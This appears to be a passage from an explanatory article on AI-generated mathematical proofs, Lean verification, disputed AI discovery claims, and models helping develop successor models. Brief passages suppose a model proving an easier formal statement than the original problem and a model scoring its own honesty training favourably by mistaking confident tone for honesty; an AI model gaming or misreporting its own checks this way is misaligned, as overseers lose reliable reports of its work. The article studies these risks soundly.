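By 8 October, 300 (42 percent) of the 719 manuscripts still in the collection had a Lean proof of their main result, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half had come out without full verification. The figures may be counts of different things, since one family can contain several manuscripts.

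OpenAI withdrew the other three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 more. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error.

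The formal statement may still not match the original question, and no proof checker can detect such a mismatch. A mismatch is unlikely for the zeta function, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition. Four days after the collection's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

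A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the result holds, but Lean has not checked the proof that people will read and learn from.

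Some of the new proofs also rely on one another. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either would leave a gap in the proof, even if a referee had carefully read all 62 pages of it.

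Translating a proof into Lean used to be the bottleneck. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of code because it used a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. But in September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November the company said the same job now took 30 hours, Quanta Magazine reports.

A model teaching itself can reliably check whether it has proved a new theorem, without an answer key, if it can translate its argument into Lean. But if it also writes the formal statement, it may prove something easier than the original problem. In the Erdős test, AI wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements, and Bloom guarded against this error by checking each of those 18 against the original problem.

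Other claims have had no public check. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. The committee says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

### New proofs and new concepts

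Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method. They add that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

In August, a model proved a result about games in which the players share quantum entanglement. The result concerns how quickly their chance of winning falls when they have to win many copies of a game at once. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that it falls at a certain rate, but he couldn't prove the much faster rate he was hoping for. His *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* says that the model's proof starts where his 2016 paper left off. The proof then gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably knew between them. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the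 problem a month earlier, and it had made little progress.

The zeta paper may contain something newer. It presents a new sieve, a method for counting numbers by filtering out those with unwanted divisors. But the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in the release cite it, and at least one follow-up has already appeared. If mathematicians keep using the sieve on other problems, there will be a good case for calling it a new tool.

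Nobody has yet pointed to a concept in the collection that compares with the matrix, so Steven Byrnes's claim that current models can't develop a new conceptual framework remains open. Marcus makes a related point, borrowed from the mathematician Terence Tao, that solving open problems is different from building theory. In August, Marcus saw no evidence that Astra could build theory. The October papers are a better test of whether it can, but few people have had time to read many of them closely.

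The broader claim that models "only recombine" is harder to defend. If it means they can't produce a true and important statement that nobody had proved before, the Lean proofs refute it. If it means they build new proofs out of existing concepts, it may well be true, but most mathematicians do the same, and it is hard to see why that should prevent a model from learning from its own proofs. A lucky search for odd examples can't explain most of the results either, since only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples.

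The Erdős test measures how well models solve problems, not how well they find them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. A model that writes a 199-page proof has to find many such statements, which is a form of choosing problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also posed some of the questions in the release. They told *Scientific American* that these questions were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

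### Comparing results with and without a checker

The Erdős test accepted only solutions with a Lean proof, and the best model solved 3 percent of the problems. OpenAI's model produced published results for about 9 percent of its 4,000 problems, most of them without a Lean proof. These figures can't show how much difference a checker makes, because the models, problems and budgets were all different. A model in the Erdős test could also run out of money while translating a correct argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the test's 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release.

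The withdrawn papers are weak evidence too. All three lacked Lean proofs, but a single error led to all three withdrawals. OpenAI may also have formalised the simpler results first, in which case the rest would contain more mistakes even if Lean had no effect on how the model worked. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification may contain serious errors.

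In the second round of First Proof, a test built from ten research problems with unpublished solutions, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The referees also judged novelty and exposition, which Lean can't do, but they would have to repeat this work for every new system.

To measure what a checker adds, researchers would have to give the same model the same problems and budget twice, once with Lean and once without, and have experts mark both sets of answers. Even that would not show what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts, because a check during training affects what the model writes next, while a check on a finished paper helps people decide whether to believe it.

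OpenAI's model tried the 4,000 problems as part of an internal evaluation, which normally leaves the weights unchanged. The proofs could still affect later models, because they are now public and Epoch AI expects that published solutions may end up in training data. A later model trained on them would be learning from an earlier model's answers, though the answers with a sound Lean proof would at least be true.

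### A disputed enzyme

Outside mathematics, a proof checker can't give the final verdict, and Strassler points out that physics still needs experiments.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude got some of the key information from people who had already done the work. Claude may still have contributed something useful, but the case would be poor evidence that it can make a discovery by itself. A laboratory test could confirm that the enzymes work, but settling the dispute would take a record of everything Claude had been given and what it added.

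### Models that help to build models

AI companies also use models to help develop better ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure could be too high if those models overrated Claude's role.

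Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace, which is compatible with the 26 percent figure. If Claude's share of the work used to take 26 percent of the time and now takes none, and everything else takes as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested more directly whether agents can do research in a July 2026 paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). They gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and access to specialised chips. The researchers who had written the original papers judged whether the agents' work was good enough to publish. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did all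 the engineering but that the judges rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to the questions.

Doing research that improves a successor differs from training on one's own judgements. Suppose Claude proposes a new way to adjust weights during training. Researchers can train one network with the old method and one with the new, then compare their errors on text that neither has seen. Claude's opinion of its idea doesn't affect the result, so a bad idea will usually fail the test. The successor may therefore improve even if Claude is a poor judge of its own work.

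Suppose Claude proposes a way to make models more honest, and another copy of Claude scores the new model's answers for honesty. The experiment is real, but the score depends on Claude's judgement. If Claude mistakes a confident tone for honesty, it may propose training that makes the new model sound more confident and then record the change as an improvement.
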